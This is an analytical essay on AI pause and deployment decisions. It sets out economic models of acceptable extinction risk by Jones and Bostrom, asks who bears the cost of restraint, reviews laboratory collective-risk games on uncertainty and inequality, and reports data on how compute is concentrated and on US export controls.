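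*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1

| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Curvature matters so much because it determines whether utility has an upper limit. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people are. When *γ* is 2 and present American consumption counts as 1, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite wealth would raise the value of life by a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. In the notation of the three states, *V* is 6 and *G* is at most 1, so the highest acceptable risk is one in seven, or 14%.

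In his second model, society chooses once between adopting the AI, with an immediate one-off risk of extinction, and carrying on with 2% growth. Jones calculates the highest risk society should accept as 1 minus the ratio of welfare without the AI to welfare with it, or *G*/(*V* + *G*). With *γ* at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth and up to 7.1% for immediate infinite consumption. The 7.1% is half of the 14% because ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same gain. When *γ* is close to 1, the two cutoffs are 35% and 93%.

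If the AI also halves mortality, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the cutoff for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29% when *γ* is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when *γ* is 3. The cutoff rises because extra years of life keep adding utility even when the utility from consumption is near its ceiling. For people who are already comfortable, most of the case for taking the gamble therefore comes from medicine.

In a brief discussion of income differences, Jones expects people in the poorest countries, and poor Americans, to be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. By his formula, if *γ* is 2 and the yearly extinction risk is 2%, Americans should not run the AI at all. A country with the same utility function but half of American consumption would value a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, so it should run the AI for about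 5.4 years and accept a total extinction risk of about 10%.

The formula gives results that aren't credible for the poorest countries. The least developed have about a fiftieth of American consumption, so with *γ* at 2 the utility of life there would be 7 − 50, or −43, and extinction would be an improvement. Jones notes reasons why a year of life may be worth at least a year's consumption, but the formula gives a lower value wherever consumption is below about 29% of the American level. Logarithmic utility avoids the problem and implies that the same country should run the AI for 29 years and accept a 44% risk. So the direction of Jones's conclusion about poor people is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

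The calculation also assumes that the poor country gets the full 10% growth. If AI added less than about 4.2 percentage points a year there, the country should refuse from the start, even with logarithmic utility. That is a real possibility, since rich countries pull further ahead in many of the scenarios that Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren (2026) simulate in *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*

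*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same kind of utility function but warns that *γ* ties humanity's willingness to risk extinction to individuals' taste for steady consumption over time, though the two may be largely unrelated. It also points out that a few people with unusually low risk aversion may decide whether to deploy transformative AI. A country's average *γ* would then be a poor guide to what the country does.

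### Bostrom on the old, the sick and the poor

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts medicine at the centre of his argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. Launching it raises average life expectancy if

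(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *p* below about 97%. This is again *G*/(*V* + *G*), with *V* at 40 years and *G* at 1,360.

The figure comes from a deliberately crude choice between launching now and never launching, and it depends on the size of the gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%, and it would vary greatly with age. Someone with 10 years left to live should accept a risk of up to 67%, but someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%.

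Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow, the best delay in his basic timing model is usually under ten years. In a more detailed version, researchers learn fastest just after they have a system capable enough to study, so he often favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which extends Jones's model to pauses, shows how sensitive such results are. Houlden found an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version a pause is best under some assumptions.

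Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Old and sick people may not survive a wait, and poor people have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour launching sooner. He argues that shorter life expectancy in poor countries outweighs the extra time their younger populations might have to wait. He also rejects the view that people gain little from living much beyond seventy, which would favour the young and a longer wait. He thinks old age seems unattractive mainly because of the illness and isolation that now come with it.

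The three invented states show how a delay could divide countries. Suppose a pause lowers the risk from 3% to 1% and costs each state a fraction *d* of its gain. If *q* is the risk after the pause, waiting is better as long as

*d* < [(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)] × [(*V* + *G*) / *G*]

The rich state would give up as much as 42% of its gain for the safer launch, the excluded state 83%, and the poor state with access only 10%. The rich and excluded states would therefore accept a pause that reduced the gains by a quarter, but the poor state with access would object. At the same 3% risk, the rich and excluded states had disagreed about whether to go ahead at all.

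Bostrom assumes that all poor people would have access to the new treatments. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but sets this aside. If most people in poor countries couldn't afford the treatments, they would gain less and have less reason to hurry. His argument therefore supports an early launch for the sake of the poor only if there is some assurance that the benefits will reach them.

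A government also can't infer what its citizens want from their interests in this narrow sense. Bostrom acknowledges that a grandmother may prefer a later date for her grandchildren's sake. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, is closer than most people to the age at which waiting goes against a person's own interests, but he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that the benefits could be wonderful but argue that rushing would destroy them. This is a disagreement about *p*. If they are right that a rushed launch would almost certainly kill everyone, all three states should refuse it, whatever their share of the gains.

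### Who pays for restraint

The cost that Jones and Bostrom measure falls on the countries that forgo growth and medical advances. It is largest where people are poor or ill and would have received the gains. *Zpomalit AI je neetické, ale závodit bez pravidel také*, an opinion piece in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, objects to slowing AI mainly because the poorest would bear a considerable part of the cost.

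Followers bear the cost of a freeze like the one in the leader and follower example, while equal caps shift much of it to the leader. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, would replace both with a limit based on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to build gravely dangerous systems starting from permitted ones.

How much a leader loses by giving up its lead depends on how much it values being in charge. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country dominates the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival dominates. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between those two. If extinction has a value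 of zero, your country should rush past a patient rival only if it values dominating the world more than 1.8 times as much as that in-between outcome (0.9/0.5). If the rival is already rushing, your country should try to get there first even if it values its own dominance slightly less than the rival's.

Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the example to argue that restraint may be easier than people assume, since each country could prefer to go slowly as long as the other does. But a government that accepts all three probabilities may still rush if it wants the lead enough.

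Restraint hurts firms and their investors first. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says a company that holds back loses customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals that release better models. She expects pausing alone to set a company back further as AI takes over AI research. A month's pause today gives competitors about a month's lead, but a competitor that could run thousands of automated researchers around the clock might gain several months. Rules that bind every firm would prevent these losses to rivals, though investors would still lose the profits they had expected from more powerful systems.

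If restraint fails and a catastrophe follows, later generations lose everything, even though they had no part in the decision. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of his calculation. When Jones includes them by discounting the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with *γ* at 2. But if AI also halves mortality, the lower discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because each future generation would live longer too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than is best for humanity.

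A pause can also hurt later generations if it goes wrong. Bostrom says that work might move to less scrupulous states, or that a pause covering AI systems but not chips and algorithms might end in a sudden and more dangerous leap. He also says a pause might become a permanent ban, so that nobody ever receives the benefits. Future people can't offer side payments to prevent these outcomes, so their interests enter the talks only if some government decides to represent them.

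### Whether existing models are enough

Supporters of restraint dispute the claim that it would hurt the poor. Rodriguez points out that if governments stopped companies from building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. Businesses would keep finding new uses for them, and she thinks nobody has come close to exhausting what present models can do.

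The threshold formula shows what this reply can achieve. Let *s* be the share of the gain that existing models can still deliver under restraint. Restraint is then worth *V* + *sG* instead of *V*, and the highest acceptable risk falls to

(1 − *s*)*G* / (*V* + *G*)

If existing models can provide 80% of the gain, the poor state with access should accept a risk of at most 4%, down from 20%. If the risk were 10%, it would favour restraint once *s* exceeded one half. So the poor state's support for restraint depends on how useful existing models are.

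There is some evidence that small AI tools are very useful in developing countries. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says these countries "do not need large models or big data centers", in a World Bank text that Cameroon Concord News ran as *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*. He recommends small, cheap tools that countries adapt to local conditions. Many places are held back by more basic problems. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two thirds lack dependable internet access. A pause in frontier AI development would not make either problem worse. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that the opportunity lies in adopting AI, which costs governments far less than an industrial policy.

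Hospodářské noviny's own example also supports the reply. Secondary-school students in Edo State, Nigeria, made as much progress in six weeks with an AI tutor as others make in one and a half to two years. The newspaper cites this as a reason not to slow down. But the World Bank tested the programme in 2024, using that year's models and with teachers present throughout. A pause imposed in 2026 would leave far better models in use, and the students who still lack an AI tutor are waiting for electricity, internet connections and teachers.

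The counter-reply is that *s* shrinks as the pause goes on, because it compares present models with those that would otherwise have arrived. Beren (2026), in *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause*, concedes that other fields would eventually progress less than they would have without a pause. He thinks this would take a while if the pause covered only research on systems that improve AI itself. Laboratories could then turn their resources to biology or materials, and he guesses that putting a frontier model's entire budget into biology would yield a 10- to 100-fold improvement there. If so, much of the medical gain that drives Jones's and Bostrom's results would survive the pause. But he admits that a selective pause would be harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to monitor the data and training tasks in every large run.

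Nobody has a good estimate of *s*. *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a forum post from September 2026, says its author hadn't seen a great analysis of how much economic growth the world would lose for each year of a frontier pause. The post proposes a test case in which the best current models become freely available and users may still adjust them, build new tools around them and run them more efficiently. These improvements would raise *s* for some time after frontier training stopped.

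Restraint could raise or lower the price of using AI. Beren expects that in an unrestrained race the leading laboratories would outbid everyone else for computing power. A pause on training could free those chips to run existing models, making the models cheaper to use. But a treaty that capped the number of chips could make them scarcer, and lower expected profits could discourage firms from building new data centres. Firms with the best permitted models would also face less pressure to cut prices if no better model could appear. e15's *Nerovnost není chudoba*, another Czech opinion piece, argues that poor countries can let rich ones pay for development and later adopt cheap, efficient models that run on ordinary phones. A pause would delay those models if they depend on further frontier training, but much less if engineers can produce them from today's systems.

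The reply also assumes continued access. The test case in the forum post starts with freely available models, which a country can keep running whatever happens to the supplier. Many of the best models are available only as a service from a foreign company, which can raise the price or withdraw the service. A poor country that relies on such a service could support a pause because existing models meet its needs, then lose access to them and end up in the same position as the excluded state.

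## Laboratory experiments on uncertainty and inequality

Bargaining and growth models predict what calculating governments would do. Experimenters interested in climate change have put similar problems to real people, mostly students playing for money. In the usual design, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common fund. Everyone keeps their remaining money if the fund reaches a target, but risks losing it if the fund falls short, even if they contributed. Experimenters can change one thing at a time, such as what the players know about the target or how much money they start with.

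*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the design that later experiments followed. Six players started with €40 each and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds towards a group target of €120, or €20 each. If a group missed the target, its members faced a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the version of the game. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, most groups missed the target, and even at a 90% risk only about half reached it. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that players contributed more when the risk was higher, but that most groups fell just short, so their members still risked losing the money they had left.

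When the risk is low enough, a group can expect to do better by missing the target. A player who pays €20 and sees the group succeed keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. At 90%, success was worth five times as much as paying nothing, but about half the groups still failed, even though all the players knew the odds and started with equal money. Agreeing on the risk was not enough for those groups, though the players also had no way to talk to each other.

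### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let the players communicate and varied what they knew. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and ran four treatments, each with ten groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips to contribute, and could buy up to ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15. Each player also received a separate €20 so that nobody would lose money overall. Players first made nonbinding proposals for the group total and nonbinding pledges of their own contributions. Then they all chose their actual contributions, once and simultaneously.

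| What the players knew | Mean proposed total | Mean actual total | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Every value within each range was equally likely, and a spinning wheel picked one after the players had contributed. Four of the twenty groups with an unknown threshold contributed more than 100 chips but still faced an 80–93% chance of disaster, and disaster occurred in all four. Two groups failed when both the threshold and the loss were known, each because one player gave far less than pledged.

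Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not measurably reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold is 150 and everyone gives 15 chips, each player's share costs €6 (ten cheap chips and five expensive ones). A player who gives nothing while the others give their 15 saves €6 but lowers the total to 135, and so loses €15 plus €0.75 in returns on the missing chips. Each player therefore does best by giving, as long as the others give too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, since the players only have to settle on the same plan. An uncertain loss doesn't change this, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than €6.

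If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the first 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. The direct return raises this to €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. The game is therefore a prisoners' dilemma, because they would all do best if everyone gave 20 chips, yet each prefers to let the others buy them. Each player would gain €10 if all ten gave everything and lose €4 if nobody gave anything.

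Theory predicts no contributions in that case, but the students did contribute, and more than a third of them gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, but when it was unknown, 82% gave less (75% when the loss was uncertain too). Their questionnaire answers indicate that they had made high proposals mainly to encourage others.

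### How much uncertainty a group can stand

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point where one game turns into the other. With a loss of *X*, a cost of *c* per expensive chip and a direct return of *b*, full cooperation can sustain itself as long as

*Q*max − *Q*min ≤ *X* / (*c* − *b*)

where *Q*max and *Q*min are the ends of the range in which the threshold may lie. With their numbers the limit is 15 / 0.95, or 15.8 chips. They tested three new ranges with 100 students each and compared them with the earlier results.

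| Range of the threshold | Value of one more chip to the player who buys it | Total needed for safety | Mean actual total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 groups safe, the rest with a 30–80% chance of escape |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 160 | 117.4 | Disaster every time |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 165 | 112.9 | Disaster every time |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 200 | 77.2 | Disaster every time |

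Cooperation broke down between an uncertainty range of 10 chips and one of 20, as the formula predicts. Cutting the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half but did not save anyone. A scientific panel could therefore reduce uncertainty a great deal without changing the outcome, and then change it substantially with one more small reduction.

The limit also rises with the size of the loss. Under the formula, the players could tolerate a range of about 32 chips if the loss were €30, and the whole range from 100 to 200 if it were €95. The experiment held the loss at €15 throughout.

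In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), fear of crossing a threshold at an unknown location made groups contribute more than they did with no threshold, but seldom enough to lower the risk of crossing it. Groups gave 77 chips on average when the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, compared with 49 when there was no threshold and each missing chip did only a little harm.

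### A warning halfway through

Players in those games faced the same uncertainty throughout, whereas a panel reports to governments that are already acting on what they believe. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) came closer to that situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people played the ten-round game in groups of six, starting with $40 each. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In two treatments, an unexpected message before round 6 narrowed the range. All players made proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6.

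| Threshold as players knew it from round 6 | Mean total | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0–240 (no warning) | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $84–156 (wide warning) | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $108–132 (narrow warning) | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also seems to have raised the chance of avoiding the loss, from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups per treatment the increase was not statistically significant. The wide warning had little effect on contributions and did not make groups more likely to avoid the loss, partly because it ruled out the low thresholds that a group could have met with small contributions.

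Even when the warning gave a narrow range, most groups aimed for its midpoint, $120. Complete safety required $132, only $2 more per player, but just two groups in ten paid it. The players shared a good estimate and still accepted a large risk.

Uncertainty did less damage here than in Magdeburg, where almost every group with a wide range was certain to fail. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that repeated play weakens the effect, but part of the difference is arithmetic. Their range started at zero, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk, while the first 100 chips in the Magdeburg game did not reduce it at all.

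This is the closest laboratory analogue to a panel that narrows uncertainty, but its conditions were probably more favorable than a real panel would face. The warning was true and reached everyone at once, and no player could dispute it or influence its content. It also left the expected threshold at $120. A panel might both narrow the estimate and report that the danger is nearer than governments had thought, which would increase the sacrifice they have to divide.

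### Players with unequal means

In the experiments described so far, the players were equals who only had to match each other's efforts. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested 240 Magdeburg students and introduced inequality, which gave players a reason to dispute who should pay. Groups of six played Milinski's game with a known target of €120 and a known 50% risk. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In half the groups, it paid in €2 a round from each player's money. In the others, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" with €40. The fund held €36 in both cases.

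If all six then paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, each rich player would end with €26 and each poor player with €14. If all six stopped paying, the rich could expect €20 each on average and the poor €14. Equal payments therefore gave the whole benefit of cooperation to the rich. If the rich instead paid enough to leave everyone with €20, the poor would gain €6 each and the rich would do no better than if everyone stopped paying. The players could also choose any division in between. The dispute was almost purely about distribution, since no fact about the danger was in doubt.

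Five of ten groups reached the target when the players were equal, and two of ten did when they were unequal. When players could announce non-binding pledges, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups reached it. With samples this small, a gap at least as large as five to two in favor of equal groups would occur by chance about 17% of the time if inequality made no difference.

The rich players' early behaviour mattered a great deal. In the first round in which they could choose, they paid €3.17 on average in the unequal groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. By the end of the game, the rich in the successful groups had caught up with the poor players' total contributions. In the failing groups, the rich contributed €12.83 each over the game and the poor €18.17, most of which the computer had taken, and the poor refused to cover the shortfall. Afterwards,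 90% of the poor players and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more.

Other experimenters have found less harm from inequality. Milinski and colleagues and Burton-Chellew and colleagues found no significant effect of unequal wealth in similar games. An experiment with 378 students at Colorado State University varied both wealth and uncertainty. Groups of six played the ten-round game three times without communicating. In some groups every player had $40, while in others three players had $50 and three had $30. With a known threshold of $120, equal groups reached it in 18 of 30 games and unequal groups in 21 of 30. When the threshold lay somewhere between $0 and $120, no group, equal or unequal, gave the $120 that would have guaranteed reaching it.

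Contributions fell by less than a fifth rather than collapsing. The unknown threshold averaged only $60, so equal groups still had about a 75% chance of keeping their money. Their overall chance was 80% when the threshold was known, because a group that missed it lost everything only half the time.

In a third version, the Colorado researchers kept the payoffs from the unknown-threshold version but changed the description. They told players that the target was $120 and that the risk would fall steadily as the fund approached it. Groups reached $120 in 27 of 69 games, compared with none of 60 when the threshold was unknown. Because the incentives were identical, the clear target had some effect of its own.

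### Which effect is larger

Uncertainty reduced the share of groups that reached the safe total more than inequality did. It lowered success by 80 percentage points in the 2012 Magdeburg game and by 60 in Colorado. In the games run by Tavoni and colleagues, inequality lowered success by 30 points without pledges and by 10 with them, while in Colorado unequal groups did slightly better than equal ones. Uncertainty had a smaller effect on contributions. An unknown threshold halved them in the one-shot game but lowered them by only about 15% in Australia and by less than 20% in Colorado.

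These experiments don't show whether uncertainty or inequality would be the larger obstacle between countries, and the two have no common unit for comparison. The uncertainty tested was very wide, with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200, while the inequality, €28 against €40, was mild by the standards of the world economy.

The experiments give better evidence on when communication helps. Pledges removed most of the damage from inequality when the threshold was known, because the rich could signal early that they would pay more and the poor could rely on it. In the 2012 game, the players with an unknown threshold also made pledges but then broke them. Communication helps people choose among plans that each of them would be willing to keep, but it does much less when each of them gains by leaving the plan. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*,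 which studied a related game, also found that communication improved results, even in culturally mixed groups, but did not change the behavior of genuine free riders.

### How far the results apply to AI

These experiments are the strongest support for the view that scientific uncertainty can block an agreement. In the 2012 game, none of ten groups succeeded when the threshold was uncertain, but eight of ten did when that uncertainty alone was removed. The instructions never mentioned climate change, and Barrett and Dannenberg argue that the results apply equally to space debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing.

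Extending these experiments to AI assumes that disaster follows beyond some level of capability, and that researchers could place that level within a fairly narrow range before developers reached it. Nobody has shown that such a level exists. If the danger grows gradually as systems improve, AI resembles the game with no threshold, where restraint is a prisoners' dilemma even though everyone knows the facts. The capability thresholds in the declaration led by Finland and Norway differ because governments would choose them. The Colorado result gives that approach some support, since a stated target improved cooperation without any new knowledge about the risk.

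If a natural threshold does exist, the games suggest that a panel should focus on locating it. Better estimates of how bad a disaster would be may add little, so long as governments already believe that it would be worse for them than restraint. Many governments do not agree even on that. Dannenberg and colleagues found in 2015 that contributions fell furthest when players knew the range of possible thresholds but not how likely each value was, which is closer to the position of governments on AI today.

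However, by the 2014 formula, players can tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold when the disaster is worse relative to the cost of avoiding it. A government that expects a moderate accident would need a precise warning to want restraint, but one that expects human extinction should want it even if the threshold could be almost anywhere, provided that others hold back too. If a government that expects extinction still refuses restraint, uncertainty about the threshold is a poor explanation.

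The players were also students with a few euros at stake, while states have parliaments, armies and firms to answer to. A later variant, *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015), used six "countries" of three players each, but three players are still very unlike a government. In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski accepts that real conferences are much more complex but holds that the game captures the basic interaction.

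That is a reasonable defence for climate change, but the basic interaction is different for AI. The experimenters counted every contribution correctly and showed it to the whole group, so nobody could pretend to have paid. But a state can promise to pause training and then train a model in secret. The games therefore don't show how states would behave if they couldn't check one another, and the explanation based on mistrust remains untested.

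The other difference is rivalry. A player who held back in these games saved some money but gained no power over the others, whereas a state that ignores a pause may gain an advantage over every state that observes it. Suppose the player who gives least in the 2012 game also wins a prize, and keeps it even if disaster strikes. If the threshold is known to be exactly 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth does better by giving nothing and letting the disaster happen whenever the prize exceeds €9.75. More science would not help this group, because its members already know everything about the danger. If the disaster also destroyed the prize, as extinction would, the prize would no longer tempt anyone to let it happen. So the games are a better guide to how states would treat a danger that nobody expects to survive than to how they would treat an accident that the leading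 state hopes to survive with its lead intact.

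## Measurements of who holds the compute and who receives the gains

Players in the laboratory games all knew how much money each player had, but governments negotiating over AI lack such exact figures. The best-known figures for computing power come from a small sample of the world's chips, and the figures for income are worse. Some arguments about who should pay are therefore partly about facts, which a scientific panel might settle.

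### The source of the 75% figure

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China 15% and all other countries 10%. The panel took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, who searched company announcements, records of model training and existing lists of supercomputers for large clusters of AI chips. They then added up the theoretical peak performance of the chips in each cluster.

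The researchers calculated the country shares from 470 systems that they could identify, some of which dated from before 2019. "Top 500" is a loose description of the result because they didn't rank the world's 500 largest clusters. Their data end in early 2025, and they estimate that the full dataset covers about 10% of the performance of all AI chips produced by then. Coverage is better at the frontier, where they found about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

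If the known systems are a tenth of the total, the American share could in principle be anything from 7.5% to 97.5%, depending on where the rest is. Neither extreme is plausible. The research organisation Epoch AI, which hosts the data, says in *GPU Clusters* that it believes the distribution is broadly representative, but warns that coverage is uneven and that country shares may change dramatically. Epoch has since marked the dataset as deprecated. The performance of the leading systems was doubling every nine months, so if that trend continued, the leading systems in October 2026 would be about four times as powerful as those in the data.

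Outsiders can't check the Chinese entries, because Epoch publishes them without names and rounds their specifications to protect its sources. A treaty capping computing power would need a fairly complete inventory of chips, but public sources cover perhaps a tenth or a fifth of them. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but a government that can't rule out large undeclared clusters in a rival's territory has reason to distrust that rival's promises, which makes the commitment problem worse.

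### Owning, hosting and renting

More recently, Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its researchers start from the number of chips each designer sells and assign them to owners using analysts' estimates, company statements and financial disclosures. This method misses some chips too, but it counts a chip that Microsoft runs in Brazil towards the American companies' share, whereas a count by location treats it as Brazilian.

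A country can therefore host AI compute without controlling it. In *AI compute sovereignty*, the Oxford-affiliated researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) separate hosting from control by asking how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They took a census of nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70% of the world market.

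ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine providers had 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, connected data centres, and that 132 of these had AI chips. The 132 regions were in 33 countries (some other accounts of the study say 32). Twenty-four of those countries had hardware suitable for training models, and the other nine could only run models that were already trained. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. More than 150 countries hosted none of these regions, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

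The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* adds two broader measures. One is the TOP500 list of high-performance computers, which governments' scientific machines have historically dominated. The other is the electrical capacity of co-location data centres, where companies rent space for equipment of any kind. The American share depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Date | US share |
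|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location (Pilz and colleagues) | Early 2025 | 75% |
| AI compute owned by five US companies (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 71% |
| Capacity of the TOP500 computers (World Bank) | June 2025 | About 50% |
| Co-location data-centre capacity (World Bank) | June 2025 | Nearly 40% |
| Public cloud regions with AI chips (Hawkins and colleagues) | Published 2025 | 26 of 132, or 20% |

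The last figure is low because a census of cloud regions counts a small site the same as an enormous one. It also leaves out private clusters such as xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. Negotiators can therefore cite real research that puts the American share at a fifth or at three quarters, depending on whether they want to play down American dominance or stress it. A panel could end such arguments by stating which measure suits which purpose. The performance of the largest clusters is the relevant figure for a cap on frontier training, while the number and size of available cloud regions probably matter more for a promise that poor countries can run existing models.

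Poor countries' share of compute is near zero by all the measures. Middle-income countries other than China and India produce 15% of the world's output but have 1% of TOP500 capacity. Africa and Latin America together have 3% of AI compute, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of co-location capacity.

Countries that lack computing capacity rent little of it from abroad, although renting could largely make up for the shortage and the World Bank stresses that computing services cross borders easily. The United States sells an estimated 87% of the world's cloud exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of US cloud exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, and lower-middle-income countries 2%. The share of low-income countries rounds to zero. These figures cover all cloud computing, and they don't show why poor countries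 buy so little. Their firms may be unable to afford it, or may have few uses for it while their records are on paper and their staff are untrained.

### Adoption and income

The best evidence on how AI adoption varies with country income is indirect. The panel reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that use in the Global South lags far behind the North and a quarter of the world's population is still offline. The cloud purchases above fit that pattern. They probably exaggerate the gap in casual use, since people can use a free chatbot on a phone without buying cloud services. But they better reflect whether firms and public services build AI into their work, which is what matters for growth.

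The money goes to a few suppliers. According to World Bank figures, Nvidia had 92% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in 2023, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had two thirds of the cloud market. Those three and Meta spent $104 billion on AI data centres in 2024, and the build-out that followed was much larger. Some of the income goes to other countries. The panel names ASML, in Europe, which makes the lithography machines for advanced chips, and TSMC, in East Asia, which makes the chips. Each is at a stage of the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. A pause in frontier AI development would also cost their home countries money, and those countries have little say in whether it happens.

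Revenue is a poor measure of gain, however. A clinic that pays $100 for software and saves $1,000 has gained more than the seller. A company's home country may also collect less tax than the company's sales suggest. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that multinational technology firms can book profits in low-tax jurisdictions, and proposes taxing AI where people use it. The panel expects AI's effects on productivity, wages and trade to remain hard to measure until governments update their statistics and developers give them more data. Until then, a country that demands a share of the gains can't say with much confidence how large they are or who has them.

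### Prices, export controls and state purchases

Most compute goes to whoever will pay for it. A few developers and cloud companies buy chips, which gives them the newest hardware first but requires an enormous initial investment. Everyone else rents chips and pays by use. Renting spares a small firm the cost of a data centre, but it can cost more than owning over long periods and at large scale, and switching providers may be difficult. A hospital in a poor country competes for rented chips with customers who can pay far more.

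Because American companies design most of the leading AI chips, the US government can decide which countries may buy them. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips. Most other countries, including India, Brazil and some members of the European Union, faced national limits, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

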